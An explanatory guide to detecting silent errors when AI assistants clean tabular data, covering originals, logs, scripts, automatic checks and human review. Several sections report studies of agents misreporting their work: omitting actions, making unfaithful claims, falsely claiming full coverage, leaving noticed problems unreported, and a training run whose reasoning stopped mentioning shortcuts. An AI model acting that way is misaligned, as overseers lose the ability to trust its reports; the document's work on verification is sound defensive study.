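A wrong income code looks like the correct codes around it, so a user needs something to compare it with to find it. Most of what the user needs for that comparison has to exist before the assistant starts work. The repair company needs an untouched original, a description of each column, a list of permitted changes, a saved script and a log. No published study appears to have measured how many silent changes each of these prevents, so the argument for them is based mainly on how the errors arise.

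### An original the assistant can't change

The manager should give the assistant a copy of the table and keep the original somewhere the assistant has no permission to write. Marking the original read-only in the same folder protects it less, because an agent that runs code with the user's permissions can often remove the mark. The manager can then reverse even a change that discards data, by going back to the original.

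The original should be the file as it came from the company's system. If someone has already opened and saved it in Excel, some identifiers may have changed before the assistant received the file, possibly without warning, since Excel's import warning doesn't cover typed or pasted data. Keeping the original takes a little storage and, if the table contains personal data, creates another copy to protect.

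### Column types and permitted changes

A short description of the columns means that programs don't have to guess:

| Column | Type | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Text | Unique, never blank |
| Date | Date, day before month | Within the period the table covers |
| Branch | Text | A name on the current branch list |
| Cost | Number, in euros | Zero or more, or blank |

If the assistant's code follows this description, MAR7 stays as text. The description should also specify how to handle a value that breaks a rule, such as the name of a new branch. The safest option is to keep the value and report it.

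Writing the description takes minutes for four columns but much longer for 200, and someone has to keep it up to date. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) tested what coding agents do with outdated instructions. Two Claude models worked on 22 bug-fixing tasks in three software projects whose instruction files named a location that had since moved. The models had the outdated instruction, a corrected one or none. They used the old location in 133 of 244 runs with the outdated instruction and in none with the corrected one. They still guessed the old location in 21 runs with no instruction, so updating a description is better than deleting it.

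The manager should also say which changes the assistant may make. For example, the instruction could read, "Calculate the average cost per branch from the recorded costs. Do not change identifiers, fill blanks or remove rows. List any date you cannot read." A reviewer can then check the work against these limits, but if a change outside them turns out to be necessary, the assistant has to stop and ask. The manager still needs to check the result, because AlShikh found that some recent models quietly altered even clear instructions.

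### When the assistant should ask

Some choices become apparent only after the assistant has read the data. *Interactive Evaluation of Language Models for Data Analysis* (Dutta, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) introduces ConDABench, a test that lets models ask about such choices. It has 1,420 problems based on published data analyses. In one, a model has to relate the ratings of low-budget horror films to their budgets. It can ask what counts as low-budget, and whether to ignore missing values or fill them in. A second AI model plays the user and looks up the answers in code that reproduces the published result.

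The models o3 and o4-mini scored well after short conversations. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5-preview had similar scores but needed substantially longer conversations, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had long conversations and lower scores. Newer models generally solved more problems with fewer exchanges. More capable models may simply guess better, so this does not show that questions are useless. The models are also old now, and the simulated user answered at once, unlike a busy manager.

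Ambig-DS, the later test with two plausible target columns, is better evidence on whether asking helps because it compared the same agents with and without the chance to ask. Asking did help, although the agents were poor at judging when they needed to ask.

A rough calculation can help to decide when a question is worth the interruption. Let p be the chance that the assistant's guess is wrong, L the time lost if it is, and c the time needed to answer. Asking saves time on average if

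p × L > c

Suppose answering a question takes two minutes and a wrong guess causes three hours of rework. If the guess has a 10% chance of being wrong, asking saves an average of 18 minutes of rework. At 1%, it saves only 1.8 minutes, so the question isn't worth asking. This calculation assumes somebody eventually notices the wrong guess. If nobody does, the loss may be much larger than three hours.

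Another problem with frequent questions is that a person who gets 20 of them may start approving suggestions without reading them. The assistant can reduce this risk by reading the whole file first and asking its questions together, before it changes anything. With each question, it should state how many rows are affected and, where possible, how the result would change. For the branch with 100 blank costs, the manager could then see that the average is 80 euros if the blanks are left out and 77 if they are filled in. If nobody is available to answer, the assistant can calculate and report both versions. It can record minor choices as assumptions instead of asking about them.

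### A script that makes the changes

The assistant should change the table by running a saved script, not by writing out a new version of the file. A script acts only on the rows and columns its code selects, and a reviewer can read and rerun it.

The instructions should explicitly ask for a script, because models in DELEGATE-52 often rewrote whole files even when they could run code. When the script is finished, the assistant should run it once from the beginning on a fresh copy of the original and deliver that output. Otherwise the delivered table may include a change that the assistant made with a separate command while experimenting.

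Scripts have disadvantages too. One wrong rule can damage thousands of rows, and the manager may need help to read the code. A later rerun may give a different result if a library such as pandas has changed, so the record should include the version numbers. Scripts are little use for edits that depend on judgement, such as rewording customers' comments. For those, the assistant can save the old and new text side by side.

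### A log for the repair company

The assistant in the invented example made three changes without mentioning them. A log of the same run would have looked like this:

| Step | Column | What the code did | Values changed | Rows before | Rows after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identifier | Converted text to dates | 27 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | Cost | Filled blanks with the company average, 50 euros | 400 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
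| 3 | Date | Removed rows with unreadable dates | 0 | 20,000 | 19,850 |

The manager can see that step 1 is a mistake and that step 2 is a choice they should overrule. Step 3 needs more detail, because the log doesn't show whether the 150 rows came from one branch. The script should save a second file with the old and new version of each changed value and a full copy of each removed row. That file should identify rows by their position in the original data, since the row identifiers may have changed.

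If pandas or another program converts values while reading the file, a count of changes that starts afterwards will miss those conversions. To avoid this, the script can first read every column as text, with automatic recognition of missing values switched off, and compare later versions with that text version.

Logging takes a few extra lines of code per step. The detailed file can become very large when a step, such as converting euros to dollars, changes every row. In that case, the rule, the count and a few examples are enough, because the original data still holds the old values.

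### What assistants leave out of their reports

The log is useful even though it would be easier to ask the assistant what it changed, because such summaries are short. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final messages with automatic records of their actions in 5,115 real coding sessions. A typical session had 59 actions, and its final message made four claims. On average, the message referred to about one action in eleven.

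Leaving out most actions is reasonable, since many only open or search files, and a complete report would be as long as the log. The researchers also used only the last message of each session, so an action the agent had reported earlier could count as omitted. Still, the omitted details could easily include a line of code that drops 150 rows.

They also found that when agents did not follow their stated plans, their reports tended to resemble the plan more than the work they had done. So if a manager approves a plan to leave blanks alone, a summary that matches the plan does not prove that the assistant left them alone.

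Reports can also contain false or unsupported claims. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from the same collection of sessions against the conversations and tool records that preceded them. They found at least one such claim in 162 reports (37%). That figure is the share of reports, not of individual claims, and most reports contain several claims.

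In a separate set of cases, where users challenged an agent's report, most of the disputed claims overstated what the agent had achieved. Only about 3% of the disputed claims were wrong numbers, but these matter for a change log. One agent added four files to a folder of six and reported a total of 14, although the folder listing showed ten.

Asking directly about coverage doesn't solve the problem. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models collections of files to review and asked them to report how they had scoped their review. All the files would have fit in the models' working memory. A file counted as covered if even one line unique to it reached the model, yet agents failed to cover at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%).

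In 409 of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed to have covered everything, and in another 213 it did not disclose that it had left files unchecked. These 622 runs were 80% of the incomplete ones. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file. A claim to have checked all 20,000 rows therefore needs a count from the program that did the checking.

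These studies concern programming and file review, so their rates may not apply to data cleaning. Models may also be improving. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But even an honest model can miscount or forget a step, so its report may still be inaccurate.

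### When the explanation and the query disagree

An assistant can describe the right calculation while its code performs a different one. Dutta and Moharir give a hypothetical example in which a user asks for revenue per customer, excluding trial accounts. The assistant says it excluded those accounts, but the query it ran includes them. Dutta and Moharir found similar mismatches in their experiment with 100 database questions.

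In one version of the experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a short summary of its intended operations before writing each query. The researchers ran each query and checked whether the answer followed from both the query and the summary. Of the 100 queries, 83 ran but only 67 passed this check, a gap of about a fifth of the queries that ran. The gap did not appear when the model wrote queries without a summary, so the summaries probably caused it.

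A third version required what Dutta and Moharir call an execution contract, a structured plan that lists the tables, filters, grouping and calculation in separate fields. It had no such gap either, since all 82 queries that ran also passed, but another check found some plans that didn't match their queries. A program can check a query against separate fields more easily than against a paragraph.

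The experiment is too small to show which kind of prompt makes the calculations themselves most reliable. For example, among correct answers produced with structured plans, the share whose queries failed the researchers' checks has a 95% interval of 26% to 67%.

Dutta and Moharir also recommend that an agent write its plan before it sees the data values, so that it can't adjust the plan to fit a convenient result. They did not test this, and it is not always practical, because an assistant can't ask about unusual blanks or duplicates without looking for them. In that case, they suggest that the agent record why it needed to see the values and how seeing them changed the plan.

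### Problems noticed but not reported

The outdated-instructions study shows that agents can come across a problem during the work and leave it out of the final report. Of the 133 runs in which agents used an old location, only 21 (16%) mentioned the mismatch in the final report. None of those reports suggested correcting the instruction, and no agent corrected it. In one project, Claude Haiku 5.5 often noted while working that the folders differed from the instructions, but only one of its final reports said so.

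Whether an agent reported the mismatch depended partly on when the agent encountered it. In 20 runs where the bug report named the faulty function, Claude Sonnet 5.5 usually encountered an outdated test command while checking its fix, and it mentioned the command in 17 of them. It never mentioned the command in the 20 runs with a vaguer bug report, where it encountered the command earlier, while reproducing the bug.

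The agents' only task was to fix a bug, so they may have treated the outdated line as irrelevant. An explicit request to report such problems might have helped, but Mehtiyev and colleagues did not test this. For data work, the script can log each unexpected value when it finds it, so the final report doesn't depend on the model's memory.

### Why written reasoning is not a reliable record

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some products show it to users. This reasoning can reveal a problem that the final report leaves out, but training can make it less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways to score well on a training task without solving it as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

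The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts also became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's explanation that the penalty caused the change. However, the run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so its percentages don't measure how often a commercial assistant hides a change to data. The result is mainly a reason not to treat the lack of a mention as evidence that nothing was changed. A note in the reasoning that the code dropped rows is useful,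 but the manager still needs to check the counts when there is no such note.

### Which records should come from the system

The system that runs the code should record what happened, and the model can explain why:

| Record | Source |
|---|---|
| Original file and delivered file | System |
| Script that ran, and software versions | System |
| Complete output, warnings and errors | System |
| Row counts and changed values | Program that compares the tables |
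| Planned steps and assumptions | Model, before the work |
| Reasons for changes and open questions | Model, with references to the log |

If the assistant writes the logging code as well as the script, it may leave a step out of both its summary and the log. A separate comparison program that the assistant can't edit avoids this problem. The manager can reuse the program for later jobs, which spreads the setup work across them.

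System records can also be misleading, especially if they keep only "success" or "failure". In the outdated-instructions study, the old test command pointed to a missing folder, so it ran no tests. The agents had passed its output through a second command that shortened it, and the system recorded the second command's success. In 64 of 80 runs, at least one attempt ran no tests, and the system flagged none of these attempts as errors. A data job could fail the same way if it reads an empty file and finishes normally, so the log should include the number of rows processed as well as the status.

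Complete records also take up space and may contain customers' details. Dutta and Moharir recommend access controls and limits on how long to keep the records. The model's explanation is still a useful guide to a long log, especially if each claim points to the entry that supports it. Yang and colleagues suggest that reports also state what the agent has not checked. The repair company's report might read: "Step 3 removed 150 rows with unreadable dates. I have not checked whether they come from one branch."

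## Automatic checks on the data and the result

A program can compare the original file and the delivered copy in seconds, once both are saved. Most automatic checks test an invariant, a property that should stay the same after a step. The manager asked only for averages, so both files should have the same number of rows, the same identifiers and the same number of blank costs. Each check finds only changes to the property it tests, so the manager needs several.

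### The repair company's results

The figures below assume that the 150 dropped jobs were typical, with an average cost of 50 euros, and that costs have a standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary) of 40 euros.

| Check | Original | Cleaned copy | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rows | 20,000 | 19,850 | The dropped rows |
| Original identifiers present | 20,000 | 19,823 | The dropped rows and the dates |
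| Total cost, in euros | 980,000 | 992,500 | Some change to the costs |
| Blank costs | 400 | 0 | The filled blanks |
| Average cost, in euros | 50 | 50 | Nothing |
| Standard deviation, in euros | 40.0 | 39.6 | Probably nothing |
| Dates among the identifiers | 0 | 27 | The dates |
| Negative costs or unknown branches | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Differences, row by row | none | 427 cells and 150 missing rows | All three changes |
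| Average for the branch with 100 blanks | 80 | 77 | The filled blanks |

Counting the rows, counting the blanks and scanning for dates each take about one line of code, and together these checks detect all three changes.

The column's average and standard deviation barely show that blanks were filled. Filling them with the average leaves the average at 50 euros. The filled cells add no variation, so the standard deviation is multiplied by √(19,600 / 20,000) = 0.99, a drop of about 1%. A list of the most common costs would be more useful, because the column now lists 400 extra jobs at exactly 50 euros.

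The three simple counts detect the three changes here because they happen to test for those kinds of change. If the assistant had instead raised 400 costs by 10%, none of the three counts would have detected it, but the total and the row-by-row comparison would have.

### Row counts and keys

A row count reveals whether an assistant dropped or duplicated rows, unless the two errors cancel out. For example, a join that loses 150 jobs and duplicates another 150 leaves the count at 20,000. Comparing the job identifiers before and after the join reveals both errors. GAO's *Assessing Data Reliability* (2019), a guide from the US Congress's audit office, recommends that auditors who link tables also confirm that the linking column has the same format and length in both, and look for records with several matches or none.

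A falling row count is a false alarm if the user asked the assistant to remove duplicates. In that case, the check should be an equation:

rows before = rows after + rows removed for a recorded reason

*Agents Propose, Code Verifies, Humans Decide* (Rankothge, Hodgkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses this equation when loading scientific tables into a database. AI agents propose how the files fit together, ordinary code checks the proposals, and a person approves them. The code quarantines any row it can't place and records the reason. After each batch, the number of rows loaded plus the number quarantined must equal the number prepared, or the system undoes the batch. The equation held for all 45.1 million values in four data sets. The code quarantined 18 of them, all Excel error codes where a measurement should have been.

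Comparing key counts can miss errors if the key is badly chosen. One of the four data sets, from a study of respiratory viruses, has 151 subjects in seven files, and the subject numbers restart at 1 in each file. A program that keeps one row per subject number would keep only 30 people and link most samples to the wrong person. Counting distinct subject numbers would not reveal this error, since both the source and the database have 30. One of the agents proposed this key, and the code rejected it because the numbers were not unique across the files.

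### The Covid-19 cases missing from England's figures

In autumn 2020, 15,841 positive Covid-19 test results failed to reach the central records of England's public health agency. In *Coronavirus update on testing and treatments*, Hancock, then health secretary, told Parliament that the results had gone missing over eight days, after the automated transfer of files from laboratories failed. People still received their own results, but the cases were missing from the published figures and contact tracers did not know about them.

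*Why using Microsoft's tool caused Covid-19 results to be lost* (BBC News, 2020) reports that the laboratories sent CSV files, which the agency's software copied into Excel templates in the old XLS format. Each template could hold about 65,000 rows, and each test took up several, so a template was full after about 1,400 cases and the software left off the rest. The government denied that the old format was the cause and attributed the loss to Excel files that exceeded a size limit and so did not upload. *Covid data loss flags fatal flaws in spreadsheet knowledge sharing*, an article from the accountancy body ICAEW, argues that outsiders cannot know the full story until the agency publishes the details.

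Counting the cases at both ends would have exposed the loss, whether whole files failed to upload or the templates cut off rows. Counting files would have worked only if whole files were missing, because cutting off rows doesn't change the number of files. Both ends have to count cases, because a count of rows would never match a count of cases.

Checking whether the daily figures were plausible would not have helped much. The missing cases averaged about 2,000 a day, and Digital Health (2020) reports that the published UK figure was still close to 7,000 towards the end of that week. An alarm for sudden jumps would have missed the loss and gone off when the agency added the missing cases, which raised the figure for Sunday 4 October to 22,961. A note on the official dashboard warned that this figure was artificially high.

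The failure probably did less harm than first feared. An early model suggested that it might have led to up to a third more infections and 30% to 40% more deaths. *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes* (Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues, 2023) compared about 15,000 affected cases with about 44,000 others from the same days. Contact tracing took three days longer on average for the affected cases. There was some evidence of extra infections outside households, but no clear difference in hospital admissions or deaths. Deaths were too rare for the study to rule out a small effect.

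### Totals and blanks

A control total is a sum that a program calculates before and after a step. In the repair company's table, filling 400 blanks with 50 euros added 20,000 euros to the total cost, and dropping 150 typical jobs removed 7,500. Together, the two changes raised the total by 12,500 euros, or about 1.3%. If the assistant had dropped 400 typical jobs, the total would have stayed exactly the same.

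Separate totals for each branch make such a coincidence less likely, but a total stays the same when two of its values swap places. For one of their data sets, Rankothge and colleagues confirmed the loaded values by comparing row counts, sums, minimums and maximums. All of these would still match if two patients' measurements had been swapped.

Comparing totals can cause false alarms because computers may round slightly differently when they add the same decimals in a different order. The check should therefore ignore differences of a cent or so. A tolerance of 2% would be much too large because it would miss the repair company's 12,500 euros.

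The check should count blanks separately for each column, and ideally for each branch. It misses a change if the assistant fills some blanks and creates the same number elsewhere. It also fails if the original data marks missing costs with a code such as −1, because the number of true blanks is then zero before and after the assistant replaces those codes.

### Types, permitted values and known traces

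A type check tests whether every entry in a column has the right type, such as text, number or date. It works well in a format that stores types, like an Excel workbook. A CSV file contains only characters, so an identifier that has been changed to the date 07/03/2026 will still pass a check that identifiers are text.

Scanning for known traces means searching for the marks a particular error leaves, such as dates in a column of names. The scan is easy to run and raises few false alarms, but it finds only the forms its programmer thought of, as the first large gene-name survey showed. If someone reformats the identifier column as numbers, the date that replaced MAR7 becomes 46088, and a scan for dates misses it. It is safer to check identifiers against a rule for their correct form. If all the company's identifiers start with letters, a check for that pattern will catch both the date and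 the number.

A check of permitted values compares each entry with a list or range, so it finds a misspelled branch name or a negative cost. It can't find a wrong value that is allowed, such as the 50 euros in the filled cells. It also flags correct entries that are new or unusual, like a branch that opened last week or a 5,000-euro heating system. GAO warns that a flagged item may have a reasonable explanation, such as a change in a column's definition over time.

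Some errors appear only when a check compares columns. In a review of cigarette exports from duty-free shops on the Mexican border, GAO divided each transaction's value by its quantity to get a price. Many of the prices were far too low, and the typical price often doubled or halved from one year to the next, even at the same port. GAO judged the values and quantities unreliable but still used the same records to study how shops filed their reports.

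*SynthCorp* (2026) describes a platform that generates data sets for testing AI agents. Six of the data sets passed all nine automatic checks of their structure, yet 6.2% of the specified relationships between columns or rows were wrong, partly because programs had filled related columns independently. In the repair company's table, a job could likewise have a completion date before its order date, even though both dates were in the permitted range. An AI model helped to identify the errors in the six data sets, so the 6.2% depends partly on its judgement.

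### Comparing every cell

A cell-by-cell comparison needs some care, but it is the most complete of these checks because it finds every difference between the original and the delivered file, including changes no one anticipated.

The program must first match each row in the result to the correct row in the original. If the assistant dropped a row near the top, a comparison by position pairs every later row with the wrong one and reports thousands of false differences. Matching by identifier avoids this but fails for the 27 identifiers that became dates. The most reliable method is to add a column of original row numbers before the assistant starts and forbid changes to that column.

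The program must also avoid converting values as it reads them. If it opens both files with pandas' default settings, it reads 00123 and 123 as the same number and reports no difference. Reading everything as text prevents this but raises false alarms when only the notation differs, as with 80 and 80.0. The user can review those differences by type instead of one at a time.

Requested changes appear in the comparison too. If the manager asks for costs in dollars, all 19,600 recorded costs will differ. The check should then apply the exchange rate to the original costs and compare the results with the new costs.

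Even a perfect match doesn't show that the data are correct, because the copy also contains any errors in the original. If the assistant delivers only an average, there is no second file to compare unless the script saves the table it used for the calculation.

### Calculating the answer a second way

An independent recalculation starts from the original file and uses a separate program. For the branch with 100 blank costs, it gives 80 euros where the assistant reported 77, so the manager can look for the cause. The recalculation does not reveal the 27 dates, because the averages don't use the identifiers.

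The two calculations need to be independent. If the same assistant writes both, it may fill the blanks both times and get 77 twice. Different methods can also give different results for good reasons. A program that leaves out blanks and one that treats them as zero will give different averages, and each may be right for some purpose.

Agreement between the two results doesn't prove that they are correct either. Dutta and Moharir point out that a query with a missing filter may give the correct answer for one version of a database and a wrong one when the data change. A small invented table with a known answer can reveal such errors. If the table includes a cancelled job costing a million euros, a query that wrongly includes cancelled jobs will produce an obviously wrong average.

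Counts allow a particularly simple recalculation. The jobs that meet a condition and the jobs that don't should add up to all jobs:

N(condition) + N(not condition) = N(all)

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) uses this equation to check answers from online databases, which may ignore a misspelled filter and return a normal-looking count. Suppose the repair company's database ignores the filter for one branch. It then returns 20,000 jobs for that branch and 20,000 for all the others, which add up to 40,000 instead of the actual total of 20,000. Dip and colleagues found at least one silent fault of this general kind in 11 of the 15 public research databases they tested, and one count was 691 times too large.

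The equation doesn't catch errors that affect both counts consistently. If the assistant asks about the wrong branch, for example, the two counts still add up. The equation can also give a false alarm. In SQL, the standard language for database queries, a job with a blank branch normally meets neither the condition "is Berlin" nor "is not Berlin", so neither count includes it.

### What to do when a check fails

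Dip and colleagues also tested what happens after a check fails. They gave seven open-weight models tasks that involved counting records in a catalogue, and planted faults that made the database return wrong counts. Without protection, the models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of the runs with faults.

| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Warn the model | 70.1% |
| Warn it and allow "cannot be determined" as an answer | 18.2% |
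| Withhold the count from the model | 1.7% |

The warnings were correct, and many of the models mentioned them, but the models usually reported the wrong number anyway. Letting the models say that the count could not be determined helped some much more than others, and between 0% and 59% of answers were still wrong, depending on the model. Withholding the count worked for all seven models. In tasks without faults, they did as well with this protection as without it.

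The protected system mostly avoided wrong answers by giving no count, so it did not solve the underlying problem. It was also less effective against faults it was not designed for, where wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%. The manager's script should therefore stop when a row count is wrong, because a model or a person can too easily ignore a warning at the end of a long log.

Stopping is reasonable only if the check rarely raises false alarms. The equation for counts should hold whenever a database applies its filters correctly, so Dip and colleagues withhold any count that breaks it. They also use rules that a program infers from past data, such as a usual range, and these can be wrong. They estimate the false-alarm rate of such a rule as

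1 / (n + 2)

where n is the number of correct examples in which the rule has held. Their system withholds a result only if this rate is 1% or less, which takes at least 98 examples. Below that number, it only warns.

### Testing the checks with planted errors

A check can contain mistakes too, so it is worth testing with planted errors. Rankothge and colleagues made nine copies of their data with one planted error each, including a row that was one cell short, a duplicated row and the words "about 12" in a column of numbers. The system let none of the errors pass silently. It quarantined the affected data in five copies, marked the missing values in one, and logged the problem in the other three.

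The system may still miss some errors. The researchers planted only kinds of error for which they already had a rule. An earlier code review had found five ways in which the software changed data without recording it, and the researchers fixed these and included at least four of them in the nine tests. The result shows that the rules work, but not how many other kinds of error exist.

The researchers' claim that the code caught every faulty proposal from the agents is also partly circular, because they counted a proposal as faulty only if it failed a check. Nine of the agents' 20 first proposals did. A bad proposal that passed every check would not be counted. Better evidence is that all five runs on each data set ended with the same keys.

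### RADAR's checks on each operation

Checks on finished files come too late to help an agent correct mistakes during a task. Yan and colleagues built RADAR, a system that checks individual operations while the agent works. They compared it with DS-STAR, the agent they had audited, on 1,054 data-analysis tasks from three public tests. The 405 silent errors that the audit found among 580 zero scores all come from these tasks.

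Yan and colleagues sorted these errors into five categories. Scope errors involve the wrong data, such as the wrong group of customers or the wrong year. Transformation errors occur when the agent reshapes or combines data incorrectly, for instance with a faulty join. The other three categories are calculation mistakes, faults in the delivered output, and data that the agent invented or could not support.

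In RADAR, the agent submits each step in a structured form that names the tables it will use. The system records what each step returns, including the column names, the number of rows and, if the agent asks for them, the values in a column. It can then compare the next step with these records.

One of RADAR's rules checks whether the value in a filter exists in the column. If a country column contains only "USA" and "Canada", a filter for "United States" finds nothing, so RADAR rejects the query and sends the agent the values that do exist. RADAR runs this check only if it has a complete list of the column's values, because "United States" might otherwise appear in rows the agent hasn't seen.

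Another RADAR rule applies when an agent joins two tables with several rows each without a condition for pairing the rows. RADAR then prompts the agent to supply a condition or confirm that every combination is intended. In the task with two top-five rankings, DS-STAR had produced 25 meaningless pairs. RADAR stopped the same kind of join before it ran, and the agent then paired the entries by rank.

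RADAR also rejects column names that don't exist. If a query with a filter or join runs but returns nothing, the system sends the agent information about the values and keys without rejecting the result, because an empty result can be correct.

RADAR skips a check whenever its evidence is incomplete, which reduces false alarms at the expense of coverage. False alarms can still occur. For example, if a user asks how many sales there were in France and the answer is none, the filter rule would wrongly flag "France". Yan and colleagues do not appear to report how often RADAR rejected a valid step.

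### Why scope errors barely fell

RADAR made 289 silent errors on the 1,054 tasks, 29% fewer than DS-STAR's 405. The number of tasks with no result also fell, from 84 to 24, so RADAR did not reduce silent errors by refusing to answer. The next table shows silent errors as a share of the tasks each system delivered, with approximate numbers calculated from those shares.

| Silent errors | DS-STAR (970 delivered) | RADAR (1,030 delivered) |
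|---|---|---|
| Transformation | 12.4% (about 120) | 3.7% (about 38) |
| Scope or selection | 17.6% (about 171) | 15.6% (about 161) |
| All other categories | 11.8% (about 114) | 8.8% (about 90) |
| Total | 41.8% (405) | 28.1% (289) |

Of the 116 silent errors that RADAR avoided, about 82 were transformation errors and only about ten were scope errors, probably because a faulty transformation often leaves a contradiction that a program can find. For example, two five-row tables combine into 25 rows, or a year in the source is missing from the result.

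A wrong choice of scope usually creates no contradiction for a check to detect. Suppose the manager asks for last year's average cost, meaning the financial year, and the assistant uses the calendar year. Every date exists, every row is genuine, and the calculation is correct. RADAR's filter rule can catch a scope error that involves a misspelled value, but not one that involves a valid but wrong value.

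The other checks miss the same kind of error. If the assistant includes warranty repairs that the manager wanted to leave out, the file still has 20,000 rows, the totals match and no cell has changed. Dutta and Moharir give similar examples, such as grouping revenue by sales office instead of by the customer's region, or selecting patients by visit date instead of diagnosis date. An independent recalculation can reveal the error only if whoever writes it makes a different choice.

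Yan and colleagues' results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because RADAR and DS-STAR differ in more than their checks. Switching off RADAR's checks, feedback and automatic repairs together raised silent errors from 289 to 377. When the researchers instead removed the step that collects evidence from the files before the analysis, silent errors rose to 409, about as many as DS-STAR made. Collecting that evidence therefore mattered at least as much as the checks. The researchers did not report how either change affected each category of error.

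The count of silent errors is probably also too low for both systems, because the audit covered only tasks that scored zero. A partly wrong answer could earn some points and be left out. RADAR did worse than DS-STAR on the easy tasks in one of the three tests, answering 80.6% correctly compared with 86.1%, although it scored about twice as high on the hard ones.

A user can detect a scope error by comparing the result with a number from outside the analysis. If the invoicing system shows 18,200 paid repairs last year and the assistant's average covers 20,000 jobs, the manager could trace the difference to the warranty repairs. GAO similarly recommends that auditors compare the number of records they receive with the agency's own totals. It also advises them to request the code that selected the records and compare it with what they asked for. A program can confirm that the code contains a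 particular filter, but someone who knows what the question meant has to decide which filters it should contain.

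## Review by people and by other models

Automatic checks miss some errors, such as an average that covers the wrong jobs. People can notice problems that no rule anticipates, and readers discovered most of the known failures in the personal assistant that Wu studied. But people also miss many errors. Panko counts nine experiments on spreadsheet inspection, with more than 1,000 participants in total, in which people found 60% of the errors on average. A second AI model can also review the work, though the evidence for relying on one is weaker.

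### What people find and what they miss

The detection rate depends heavily on the kind of error. Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, gives rough figures from several spreadsheet studies:

| Kind of error | Example | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Typing a wrong number or pointing to the wrong cell | 85% to 99% |
| Formula error | Using the wrong calculation | 40% to 60% |
| Modelling error | Leaving out something the spreadsheet needs | About 0% |

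Omissions are hard to find because nothing in the spreadsheet draws attention to them. In one experiment Panko describes, people estimated the cost of a wall that two workers would build in three eight-hour days. Many left out the number of workers, the number of days or the hours per day. To a reviewer, a formula with one of these missing still looks like a sensible multiplication.

Similarly, people who proofread a text find 85% to 95% of misspellings that don't form a word, such as "ther" for "there", but only about 70% of those that do, such as "love" for "live". By the same pattern, a date among the identifiers in the repair company's table should be easier to notice than a filled-in cost of 50 euros, which looks like a real value.

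In a 1993 study that Panko cites, people with more spreadsheet experience finished their inspections sooner but found no more errors.

### Anderson's test of 65 people and 11 tools

For a 2004 master's thesis at Massey University in New Zealand, Warren Anderson planted 15 errors in a spreadsheet and compared how well 11 auditing tools and 65 people inspecting it by hand could find them. The participants had used spreadsheets for an average of 6.8 years and worked in a simulated version of Excel that collected data on their inspections. A tool scored one point for flagging an error, none for missing it, and part of a point for an unclear result.

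Aurigemma and Panko reproduce the results in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*. The table shows eight of the 15 errors:

| Planted error | People | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Value stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| Year 2000 date problem | 2% | 36% |
| Formula adds the wrong cell | 42% | 55% |
| 25 typed instead of the cell reference C25 | 55% | 36% |
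| Typing error in the data | 32% | 0% |
| Variable left out | 58% | 18% |
| Incorrect range | 57% | 9% |
| Calculation in the wrong order | 57% | 9% |
| Average of all 15 errors | 37% | 27% |

The first row matters most for type conversion. If a cost of 80 euros is stored as text, the cell still displays 80, but Excel leaves it out of the column's sum. A person sees the displayed value, while a program can test the type of every cell. Some people have used this kind of error on purpose. *Spreadsheet Errors* describes auditing software that checks tax spreadsheets for numbers stored as text and right-aligned to look like the other numbers, which makes the column total, and possibly the tax, too low.

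An assistant that converts costs to text could cause the same error by accident, and a reader would probably miss it. Conversions that change the display, such as MAR7 becoming a date, are easier to recognise, but the reader still has to come across one of the 27 affected rows among 20,000. A program should therefore check data types even if a person also reads the table.

Anderson's participants did much better than the tools on the omitted variable, which 58% of the participants found. Panko's figure for omissions, about zero, covers things missing from the whole model, whereas Anderson's variable was probably missing from one formula but still visible elsewhere on the sheet. Panko's range for slips looks too high for data errors, since only 32% of Anderson's participants found the typing error. None of the tools found it, because a wrong number can be as plausible as the right one.

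### Planted errors and natural ones

An auditing tool's score depends on who made the errors in the test. In a 2001 study by Nixon and O'Hara, the best tool scored 84% on 17 planted errors. Aurigemma and Panko suspected that such results were too favourable, because people tend to plant errors that are easy to define, which are often the ones that tools look for.

One study used errors that students had made unintentionally while building a two-year income forecast from a written description. The students' 44 spreadsheets contained 97 errors. Five students ran two tools, Excel's Error Check and Spreadsheet Professional, on all the spreadsheets. Other students each inspected one spreadsheet by hand.

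| | People | Two tools |
|---|---|---|
| All errors (97) | 56% | 0.52% |
| Planning errors (81) | 48% | 0.25% |
| Execution errors (16) | 69% | 1.88% |

People inspecting by hand found 54 of the 97 errors. Five students each ran two tools on the same errors, which gave 970 chances for a useful flag, and they recorded five, all from one student. The conditions favoured the software, because the students knew where the errors were and counted a flag as useful if it could have helped an inspector even slightly. The people inspecting by hand did not know whether their spreadsheet contained any errors.

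Most of the errors were planning errors, which a person makes before typing anything. For example, someone who misunderstands how to calculate a tax can write a tidy, consistent formula that gives the wrong answer, and the software has nothing to flag.

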